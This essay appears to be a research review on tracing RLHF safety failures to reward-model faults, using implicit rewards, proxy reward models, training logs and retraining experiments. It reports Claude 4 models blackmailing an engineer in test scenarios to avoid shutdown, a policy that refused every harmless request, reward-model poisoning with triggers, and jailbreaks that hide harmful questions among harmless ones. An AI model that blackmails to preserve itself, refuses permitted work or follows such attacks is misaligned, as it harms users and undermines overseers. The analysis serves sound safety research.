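The main objection to ReGap is that it is computed from the policy whose failure the team wants to explain. If a policy readily gives a harmful answer, it assigns that answer a high probability, which lowers ReGap. This happens whether the original reward scored the harmful answer too highly or ranked the pair correctly but the policy didn't learn from it.

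The backdoor test can't separate these explanations because all five models learned from poisoned comparisons, so it includes no case where the policy failed despite a sound reward.

Xie and colleagues' result on Vicuna-13B shows the problem more clearly. They compared prompts that got past the model's refusals with prompts that did not, and a randomly chosen prompt from the first group had a lower ReGap than one from the second about 97% of the time. But Vicuna's developers trained it to imitate conversations that users had shared, without reinforcement learning, so it never had a training reward that could have been wrong. The formula still produces an "implicit reward" for Vicuna, as it does for any model fine-tuned from another.

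A fault in the reward model may also not show in the policy's behaviour. When Rando and Tramèr mislabelled 0.5% of the comparisons, their 7-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on prompts with the trigger fell from 73% to 43%, and with 4% mislabelled it fell to 30%. Yet the policies trained with these reward models stayed safe until about 5% of the data was mislabelled. Re-scoring with the actual reward model would have exposed the fault at 0.5%, whereas a measure based on the policy would probably have shown little. The fault could still affect the policy with further training. With 3% of the data mislabelled, the backdoor appeared when they trained the policy for two passes over the prompts instead of one.

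### Finding prompts that training barely changed

The best reply to the objection is that ReGap is still useful for showing where training had an effect. Safety training usually makes a model much more inclined to refuse harmful requests. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) compared base models with their safety-trained versions in three model families, on 520 openly harmful requests. It measured how strongly each model favoured opening its response with a refusal word over an agreeing one. The trained version favoured refusal more than the base model did on 97.5% to 99.8% of the requests. The average shift was 5.0 logits in one family, which multiplies the odds of a refusal word by about 150, and more than 11 logits in the other two.

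A failing prompt with a ReGap near zero stands out against that background. Training changed the probabilities of the safe and harmful responses by about the same factor, so any difference in how the reward would have scored them had little effect on the policy. A sensible next step is to write more prompts of the same kind and check whether their values are also low. If they are, the team has found a class of prompts that needs training data, though it can't tell whether the old reward would have scored them correctly.

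The choice of reference model determines which training ReGap measures. Outsiders often have only the base model, so their ReGap covers all later training, including fine-tuning on examples, which uses no reward. The recipe for the backdoored models included such a stage, which contained the poisoned examples. A developer who trains another company's model further can measure its own training separately, because it has the model from before and after that training. If ReGap between those two is clearly positive on a failing prompt, the failure was probably already in the model the developer received. If it is clearly negative, the developer's own training made things worse, and the developer has the reward for that stage and can re-score the pair with it.

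Changes in wording are another source of error for implicit reward models. Razin and colleagues trained ordinary and implicit reward models on the same comparisons, in which the better response always agreed with a statement and the worse one disagreed. Both kinds ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases of those responses, the ordinary models were still right every time, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time. Raising the probability of one phrase can lower the probability of another with the same meaning, because only one of them can fill a given place in the sentence. The implicit models did as well as the ordinary ones, or better, when the subject changed instead, such as from general chat to mathematics or code.

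A safe response written by a person could have a low implicit reward only because the policy would have phrased it differently. This effect may be weaker in a policy trained by reinforcement learning than in models trained directly on comparisons. Sampling the safe responses from the policy avoids much of the problem, and scoring a few paraphrases of each response will show how much remains.

### Rebuilding a separate reward model

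The probabilities that ReGap needs are often unavailable for closed models. A related approach uses only sampled responses. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small models to avoid toxic language, then fitted a new reward to the difference between their outputs before and after training. The recovered rewards matched human labels with up to 85% accuracy. But the fitting used non-toxic outputs from the trained model and toxic ones from the original, so it relied on knowing what the reward was for, which an auditor looking for an unknown fault wouldn't know.

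Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) dropped that requirement in *IR³*. They trained a separate network to pick out the one response in five that came from the trained model rather than from the model before training. To do this well, the network has to give higher scores to whatever training encouraged. In tests on policies trained with five known reward models, it ranked 84% to 88% of response pairs the same way as the true reward.

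They also trained new policies on the rebuilt rewards. When GPT-4 compared the outputs, the new policies won about 48% of the time against the originals. The rebuilt reward therefore produced almost the same behaviour as the true one, even though the two disagreed on about one pair in seven. Both papers acknowledge that different rewards can lead to the same policy. The pairs on which the rewards disagree could include the failure the team is investigating, and the policy's outputs would not reveal it.

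### Public reward models as proxies

A proxy reward model avoids the circularity because its scores don't depend on the policy under investigation. The drawback is that it wasn't used to train that policy. *Safety in Batches?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example of what proxies can and can't add.

Researchers studied prompts that contain several questions at once, a common way to cut costs. Models that refused a harmful question on its own often answered it when it came with harmless ones. On a benchmark of 100 harmful questions, three closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google refused every question asked alone, but answered in 52% to 66% of cases when harmless questions were added.

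Kim and colleagues had no access to the rewards used to train these models, so they used four public reward models to score three ways of responding: refusing everything, refusing only the harmful question, and answering everything. As they added harmless questions, the scores of both safe strategies fell relative to answering everything in all four reward models. Beyond a certain number of questions, answering everything scored higher than refusing everything.

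This last result is hard to interpret. Refusing everything also means refusing harmless questions, and a reward model that penalises needless refusals should score it lower as the number of those questions grows. The result is still a ranking error, but much of the error may come from a reasonable penalty on over-refusal.

Refusing only the harmful question makes a fairer comparison, because that response differs from full compliance in a single answer. Its lead over full compliance also shrank in longer lists of questions, but this too could happen without the reward model becoming worse at recognising harm. If the model roughly averages the quality of the answers, one bad answer counts for less in a longer list. In a made-up example, a gap of 6 for one question would fall to 0.5 for twelve. Training on such scores might still push too weakly towards the safe response.

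### Was it the unfamiliar format?

Reward models may have seen few prompts with many questions, and unfamiliar input can make their scores unreliable. Kim and colleagues offer evidence that this was not why the safe strategies lost some of their lead. With the format unchanged, they kept more of it when the harmful question came last instead of first, and their lead was larger when the prompt contained two harmful questions instead of one. The policies also gave harmful answers less often in both cases.

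The reward models were therefore responding to the harmful content and its position, so format alone can't explain the results. But an unfamiliar format could still have weakened all the scores while leaving some sensitivity to harm. Averaging would also predict the second result, since two bad answers lower an average more than one does. A useful control would use harmless questions with one wrong answer among the replies. If the score gap between those replies and a fully correct set shrank just as fast, the problem would be with long lists in general rather than with safety.

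Kim and colleagues also tried to fix the problem. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on pairs of safe and harmful responses to 500 prompts with several questions, and the rate of harmful answers fell from 41.3% to 0.5%. Training on the safe responses alone reduced it only to 23.8%. They conclude that the model failed because it preferred safe responses too weakly, not because it lacked practice with the format. The result is stronger evidence for the fix than for their explanation of the cause. Pairs also show the model what to avoid, so they could work better whether the old reward was faulty or had never been applied to such prompts.

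### What agreement among proxies supports

Agreement among these four reward models is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent ones, because the models are closely related. Three are built on Llama models, and two come from the same developer, Skywork. Christian and colleagues found that reward models inherit some biases from the language models they are built on. AI judges from different companies also often make the same mistakes. If the four models' errors had a correlation of 0.6 (an invented figure), together they would provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent models.

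Agreement among the proxies makes it less likely that the result is a quirk of one reward model. It supports the claim that reward models trained on public preference data tend to have this weakness, which gives developers a good reason to test their own. The team can strengthen that claim by choosing proxies with different base models and training data, and it should drop any proxy that fails on the control pairs. Disagreement suggests that the ranking depends on choices that vary between developers, so the closed model's reward could produce either ranking.

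Proxies cannot establish how a closed model's own reward ranked the pair, however many are used. That reward may include components that no public model has, and any of these could reverse the ranking. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not fully reflect the signal that trained each model. The closed models' failures on the prompts where the proxies' gaps were small do not establish the ranking either, because a sound reward could have led to the same failures if training never applied it to prompts with several questions.

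An outside team can still make its result easy to check by sending the developer the matched pairs, the control pairs and the proxy scores, and asking for the sign of each gap under the real training reward. The developer can answer without revealing the reward model.

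## What a score gap shows about the cause of a failure

A score gap shows which of two responses the reward model scored higher, and by how much. Whether that preference caused the failure also depends on what the policy did before reinforcement learning and on which prompts and responses training used. The table gives the usual reading of each outcome and the other explanations that the outcome doesn't rule out.

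| Outcome | What it supports | What else may explain the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful response wins | The reward would push the policy towards harm if training compared these responses | The policy already behaved this way, or training never sampled such responses |
| Near-tie | The reward did little to separate the two | The habit came from the reference model or from other prompts |
| Safe response wins | The reward favoured safety on this pair | The gap was too small, safe responses were too rare, or training had no such prompts |

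### When the harmful response wins

A ranking error is good evidence that the reward model is at fault, especially if such errors are more common on prompts where the policy fails than on comparable prompts it handles safely. It doesn't prove that training reinforced the behaviour.

The policy and the reward model may share a fault. Developers often build both on the same pretrained language model, and both can inherit its biases, as Christian and colleagues found for reward models. If the pretrained model treats any professional-sounding question as innocent, the policy may answer a dangerous one and the reward model may score the answer highly, even though neither influenced the other. Sampling from the reference model tests this. If it gave harmful answers 30% of the time and the trained policy gives them 31% of the time (invented numbers), the reward probably didn't create the habit,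 though it failed to remove it.

Comparing two responses also ignores the policy's other responses. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed which responses gain probability under policy gradient methods, the usual reinforcement learning algorithms for language models. A response that scores below the policy's average on a prompt generally loses probability, even if it scores higher than it deserves. Suppose a harmful answer scores 2.6, a good refusal scores 1.2, and the policy's responses average 3.0. The reward model has ranked the pair wrongly, but training would tend to make both responses rarer. The team should therefore record the policy's average score on each prompt, using samples from when the behaviour appeared.

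Shang and colleagues also prove that wrong scores barely affect training if the starting policy almost never writes the responses that receive them. The proof covers a simplified policy with a single prompt. The maximum probability it allows for those responses shrinks exponentially as training gets longer, so the result is more reassuring for short runs than for long ones.

A reward model can lose accuracy as the policy changes, as *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found in a toy experiment. A transcript from the end of a run may therefore show a reward model error that did not affect the responses the policy wrote when the failing behavior began. Scoring responses from earlier checkpoints would show whether the error was already present then.

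### A near-tie that ended in constant refusals

A near-tie suggests that the reward had little effect on that prompt, so the policy may have kept the behavior from the reference model or learned it on other prompts. But near-ties are not always harmless, since Mu and colleagues describe one that accompanied a complete failure, in this case over-refusal.

Researchers trained a policy on human safety data to compare with their rule-based rewards. Their first version refused every harmless request in the evaluation set. The preference model gave needless refusals of harmless prompts almost the same average score as helpful answers.

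They traced this to the comparison data. They had asked annotators for diverse responses but had not said how many harmless prompts should include a bad refusal. Only a third did, so the data had three times as many highly ranked refusals as low-ranked ones. This imbalance was enough to cause the problem even though safety comparisons made up only 1% of the preference model's data.

To correct it, they replaced one of the lower-ranked responses to each harmless prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50. The next policy no longer refused everything, but in the human evaluation it still refused about 15% of harmless requests, compared with 2% for a policy trained only for helpfulness and 3% for the one trained with rule-based rewards.

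This is fairly strong evidence that the preference model caused the problem. The correction changed only lower-ranked responses, while the earlier fine-tuning stage used only the ideal ones. If nothing else differed between the two runs, the correction could have affected the policy only through the preference model.

It's less clear why a near-tie led to refusals every time. Mu and colleagues say that the similar scores made the reward easier to exploit. Refusals may have earned high scores on harmful prompts, and the reward may have done too little to stop them from spreading to harmless ones. The published scores are also averages, so refusals may have scored highest on many individual prompts.

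### Why a correct ranking may not be enough

If the safe response scores higher, the next step is to check whether the gap is large enough. Under the standard formula, ideal training multiplies the odds of the safe response by e^(score gap / β). Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the worse response can therefore stay more likely if the reference model favours it strongly enough.

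Suppose the model can write only a harmful response or a safe one, and the reference model writes the harmful one 1,000 times as often. With β at 0.1, a gap of 0.5 multiplies the odds of the safe response by e^5, or about 148. The odds still favour the harmful response by about 6.7 to 1, so the policy writes it 87% of the time. A gap of 1.0 multiplies the odds of the safe response by e^10, or about 22,000, and the policy then writes the harmful response about 4% of the time.

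The table extends this invented example to a stronger penalty.

| Score gap | Share of harmful responses, β = 0.1 | Share of harmful responses, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 99.7% |
| 1.0 | 4% | 99.3% |
| 2.0 | under 0.001% | 95% |

The two responses become equally likely when the gap equals β times the logarithm of the reference odds. Here that is 0.1 × 6.9, or 0.69. A team that knows β and can estimate how often the reference model fails can calculate this gap and compare it with the one it measured.

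Real training may achieve less than this. If the reference model writes a safe response about once in 1,000 samples, fewer than 1% of groups of eight samples will include one. In the other groups, training has no safe response to reinforce, however high the reward for one would have been. Giving the policy some safe answers to imitate before reinforcement learning would probably help more than improving the reward.

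Training can even make a harmful response more likely relative to a safe one that scores higher. In the simplest setting that Shang and colleagues analyse, the push on a response is its probability times the difference between its score and the average. Suppose the policy writes useless answers 70% of the time (score −1), harmful answers 29% of the time (score 0.8) and safe answers 1% of the time (score 1.0). The average is about −0.46. The safe answer is furthest above the average, but the harmful answer gets about 25 times the push because it is much more common. The policy may then settle on harmful answers for a long time before it moves to safe ones. The standard formula doesn't capture this because it describes only the end point of ideal training.

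Some experimental evidence suggests that training can leave a wrong preference in place. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) used DPO to train GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2-7B on the HH-RLHF comparisons. When the reference model gave the worse response a higher probability, training rarely reversed the order, even though the loss kept falling. Yang and colleagues explain that DPO's loss measures improvement over the reference model, so a policy can improve by that measure and still favour the worse response.

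### Checking the training logs

Even a large gap has no direct effect if training never used prompts of that kind. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that training applies the reward only to the training prompts and to responses sampled from the current policy. Accuracy on other pairs can therefore be misleading. The training logs show which prompts and responses the reward model scored.

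The team first searches for training prompts that resemble the failing one. Disguised requests may share few words, so the team should search by meaning and have people read the closest matches. The matches should also have similar tools, system prompts and conversation lengths. The team then collects every response the policy wrote to those prompts, along with its logged reward, and labels each response as harmful or safe. Training used these logged rewards, so this check doesn't depend on rebuilding the pipeline correctly.

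Suppose the search finds 300 similar prompts with eight responses each. On 210 of them all the responses are safe, on 30 all are harmful, and on 60 there are some of each. Only those 60 show which kind the reward favoured. If the harmful responses have the higher average reward on 42 of them, training probably reinforced harm. If they have it on only 6, the reward mostly favoured safety and the team should look for another cause. If the search finds just three similar prompts in the whole run, a gap in the training data becomes the more likely explanation. (These numbers are invented.)

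Finding no similar prompts doesn't completely rule out the reward as the cause, because the goblin habit OpenAI investigated also spread to prompts where the reward never applied.

The logs need to include the text of the responses. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) had only hashes of the responses, short codes that can confirm a text but not recover it, so he had to generate new responses from a saved checkpoint for part of the study.

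One experiment tested whether software could find the training responses that had taught a model a behaviour. The experimenter gave a model with 1.5 billion parameters a bonus for replying "QZXBT" to the made-up word "frobnitz", so he knew which responses were responsible. The methods he tested compare each response's gradient, which describes how the response would change the model's parameters, with the change that would produce the behaviour. In two of three runs, ranking training steps by gradient size alone, without reference to the behaviour, matched or beat the best of these methods. The methods mostly identified steps where the model had learned something, and could not reliably pick out the responses that taught the behaviour. For now, reading the logs is probably a better use of an auditor's time.

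### Four scores to separate the prompt from the response

A reward model may score a harmful response too highly because the prompt disguises the request's purpose, or because the model fails to detect the harm in the response itself. To tell these causes apart, the team scores the same two responses under the original disguised prompt and again under a request that plainly states the harmful purpose.

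The table shows two invented rewards with identical scores under the disguised prompt.

| Reward and prompt | Safe response | Harmful response | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward A, disguised | 1.8 | 2.6 | −0.8 |
| Reward A, plain | 1.1 | −1.4 | +2.5 |
| Reward B, disguised | 1.8 | 2.6 | −0.8 |
| Reward B, plain | 0.9 | 1.6 | −0.7 |

Only the gaps can be compared between the two prompts. Reward A's gap rises by 3.3 when the prompt states the purpose, so the disguise seems to have caused its scoring error. To correct this, Reward A needs training comparisons that include disguised prompts, or a safety score that depends on what the response contains. A reward like A would fit o3's behaviour on the pyrotechnics question, which o3 answered in full until the wording hinted at misuse.

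Reward B's gap barely changes. Reward B misses the harm even when it is explicit in the prompt, so adding disguised prompts with the same kind of labels would probably not help. It needs either labels from people who can recognise the dangerous details or a more capable grader.

The result for Reward A has another possible explanation. Some rewards score any refusal higher when the prompt sounds dangerous, whatever the other response says. The test should therefore use a safe answer as the safe response and add a refusal as a third text. If the refusal scores higher than the harmful answer under the plain request but the safe answer doesn't, the reward is probably responding to alarming prompts and refusal wording.

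The responses also have to fit both prompts. If the policy wrote its harmful answer as a scene from a story, the scene may score lower under a plain request because the user didn't ask for a story. The plain request should also be for a story, and differ from the original prompt only in its stated purpose. The team can check the fit by scoring a harmless scene in the same style under both prompts. If the harmless scene's score falls as much relative to the safe response's as the harmful scene's does, the change in the gap comes from the mismatch between the story format and the plain request.

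With a rule-based grader, the classifier may put the plain request in a different category, which changes the weights. The team should then score it again with the original category to see how much of the change the classifier caused. The test doesn't help with a judge that sees only the response, because its scores will be the same under both prompts.

### Anthropic's blackmail investigation

Anthropic had to choose between explanations like these when, in fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three causes. The rewards meant to teach good behaviour might have accidentally encouraged blackmail. The behaviour might have spread from other parts of training, such as capability tasks, or safety training might have left a gap, so that the model fell back on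 what it had learned in pretraining. They now think the third cause is largely responsible.

The vast majority of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat without tools, while the failures occurred when the model acted as an agent with tools. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This suggests that safety training had shaped the Claude character more than the model's general expectations of AI, many of which probably came from science fiction. Further training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

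The researchers then ran reinforcement learning on several versions of a smaller model. The benefit of the documents lasted, and behaviour improved even in the version that had not seen them. If the rewards had encouraged misconduct, misconduct should have become more common.

This last experiment is the most direct evidence about the rewards, but it used only training tasks aimed at harmlessness. It therefore counts against the first explanation more than the second, which is about the rest of training. The result with documents and stories shows that changing the model's expectations helps, but that change could help even if something else caused the problem.

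The published evidence does not include re-scoring. The closest experiment was an attempt to choose good training examples. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 transcripts that an AI judge had checked for good behaviour reduced misconduct from 22% to 15%. Choosing transcripts by their preference model scores was even less effective. Kutasov and colleagues think the preference model, like Claude, was poorly calibrated about how to behave in these situations.

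If training included almost no situations like those in the blackmail transcripts, the preference model's scores for such situations had little chance to cause the behaviour. Re-scoring the transcripts might still have produced near-ties or ranking errors, which would have made the reward look responsible. The preference model and the policy could both have lacked experience with these situations.

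### How well rankings predict the trained policy

Several groups have tested whether reward models that rank more pairs correctly also produce better policies. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used nine reward models to choose training pairs for the same language model, trained it with DPO, and collected 12,190 human votes on the results. Accuracy on human preferences predicted the votes best, with a correlation of about 0.77, but with only nine reward models the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95.

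A reward model's performance on its weaker categories predicted the votes better than its average performance did. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit any weak area during training. Auditors therefore have good reason to report each type of harm separately.

Malik and colleagues found that how well a reward model's benchmark score predicts results depends on how developers use the reward. They tested 113 reward models by having each choose the best of 16 responses, and RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses. They also used 17 reward models to train policies by reinforcement learning. Low benchmark scores somewhat predicted poor results, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Even top scorers often failed to improve a policy that had started from a different model than the reward model had.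 Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training.

Results from other studies are even weaker. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between reward model accuracy and policy performance, and reward models with similar accuracy led to different policies. In *R-Align* (2026), two AI judges scored 87.9 and 88.5 on RewardBench 2 and were then used to train the same 8-billion-parameter model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with the slightly higher-scoring judge collapsed while the other kept improving.

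Shang and colleagues tried to improve the measure by ignoring ranking errors in which the worse responses scored below the policy's average, since training should make those responses rarer. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The new measure usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with those results stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

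Narrower tests of a reward model may better predict how a trained policy behaves. Liu and colleagues found with RM-Bench that reward models that scored a correct answer above a longer or more formatted wrong one tended to produce policies that relied less on style. An audit is also narrow, because its pairs come from one type of failure. But these experiments measured general quality or style, so they don't show how well ranking errors on disguised dangerous requests predict harmful answers.

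### Correcting the reward and training again

The strongest test is to correct the suspected fault and repeat the training. Both runs should start from the same checkpoint and use the same prompts, number of steps and β, so that only the reward differs. When Anthropic suspects a particular training task, it runs similar experiments with and without that task.

The team should measure the failure rate before training as well as after each run. The next table, with invented rates, shows why.

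| Before training | Old reward | Corrected reward | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 22% | 5% | The old reward produced the failure |
| 22% | 21% | 5% | The old reward left an earlier habit in place |
| 4% | 22% | 21% | The cause lies elsewhere, or the correction missed it |

The corrected reward works equally well in the first two rows, but the old reward made the policy worse only in the first. Without the starting rate, a team could easily mistake the second case for the first.

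In an earlier version of his experiment, Nautiyal removed the responses that had earned the bonus and trained again. The planted behaviour fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of other responses at random made no difference, so the drop did not come from having less data. A team correcting a reward can use a similar control by making about as many changes to unrelated pairs and checking that the failure rate stays the same.

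In one of those runs, the model still gave the planted reply on about 65% of test prompts after he had removed the rewarded responses. It had learned the association from ten examples before reinforcement learning began, and the bonus had only strengthened it. Real failures can also have two causes, so a partial improvement doesn't mean the diagnosis was wrong.

One run of each kind is not enough. In Nautiyal's main experiment, three runs with identical settings ended with the behaviour at 100%, 40% and 70%, a standard deviation of 30 points. With that much variation, a team would need about 35 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference. Larger training runs may vary less, since Nautiyal's used a small model and small batches, but few developers could afford to repeat a full run even five times. It is more practical to repeat a short stretch of training from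 a checkpoint saved just before the failure appeared, or to use a smaller policy that shows the same failure.

The failures used to measure the result should come from attack families that were not used to correct the reward. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios similar to their blackmail tests greatly reduced misconduct on those tests but did not improve behaviour on a separate automated audit.

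The team also needs to measure over-refusal in every run, using harmless requests on the same subject. If the corrected reward reduces harmful answers from 22% to 5% but raises needless refusals from 3% to 25%, the policy has probably learned to avoid the subject, and the original fault may remain.
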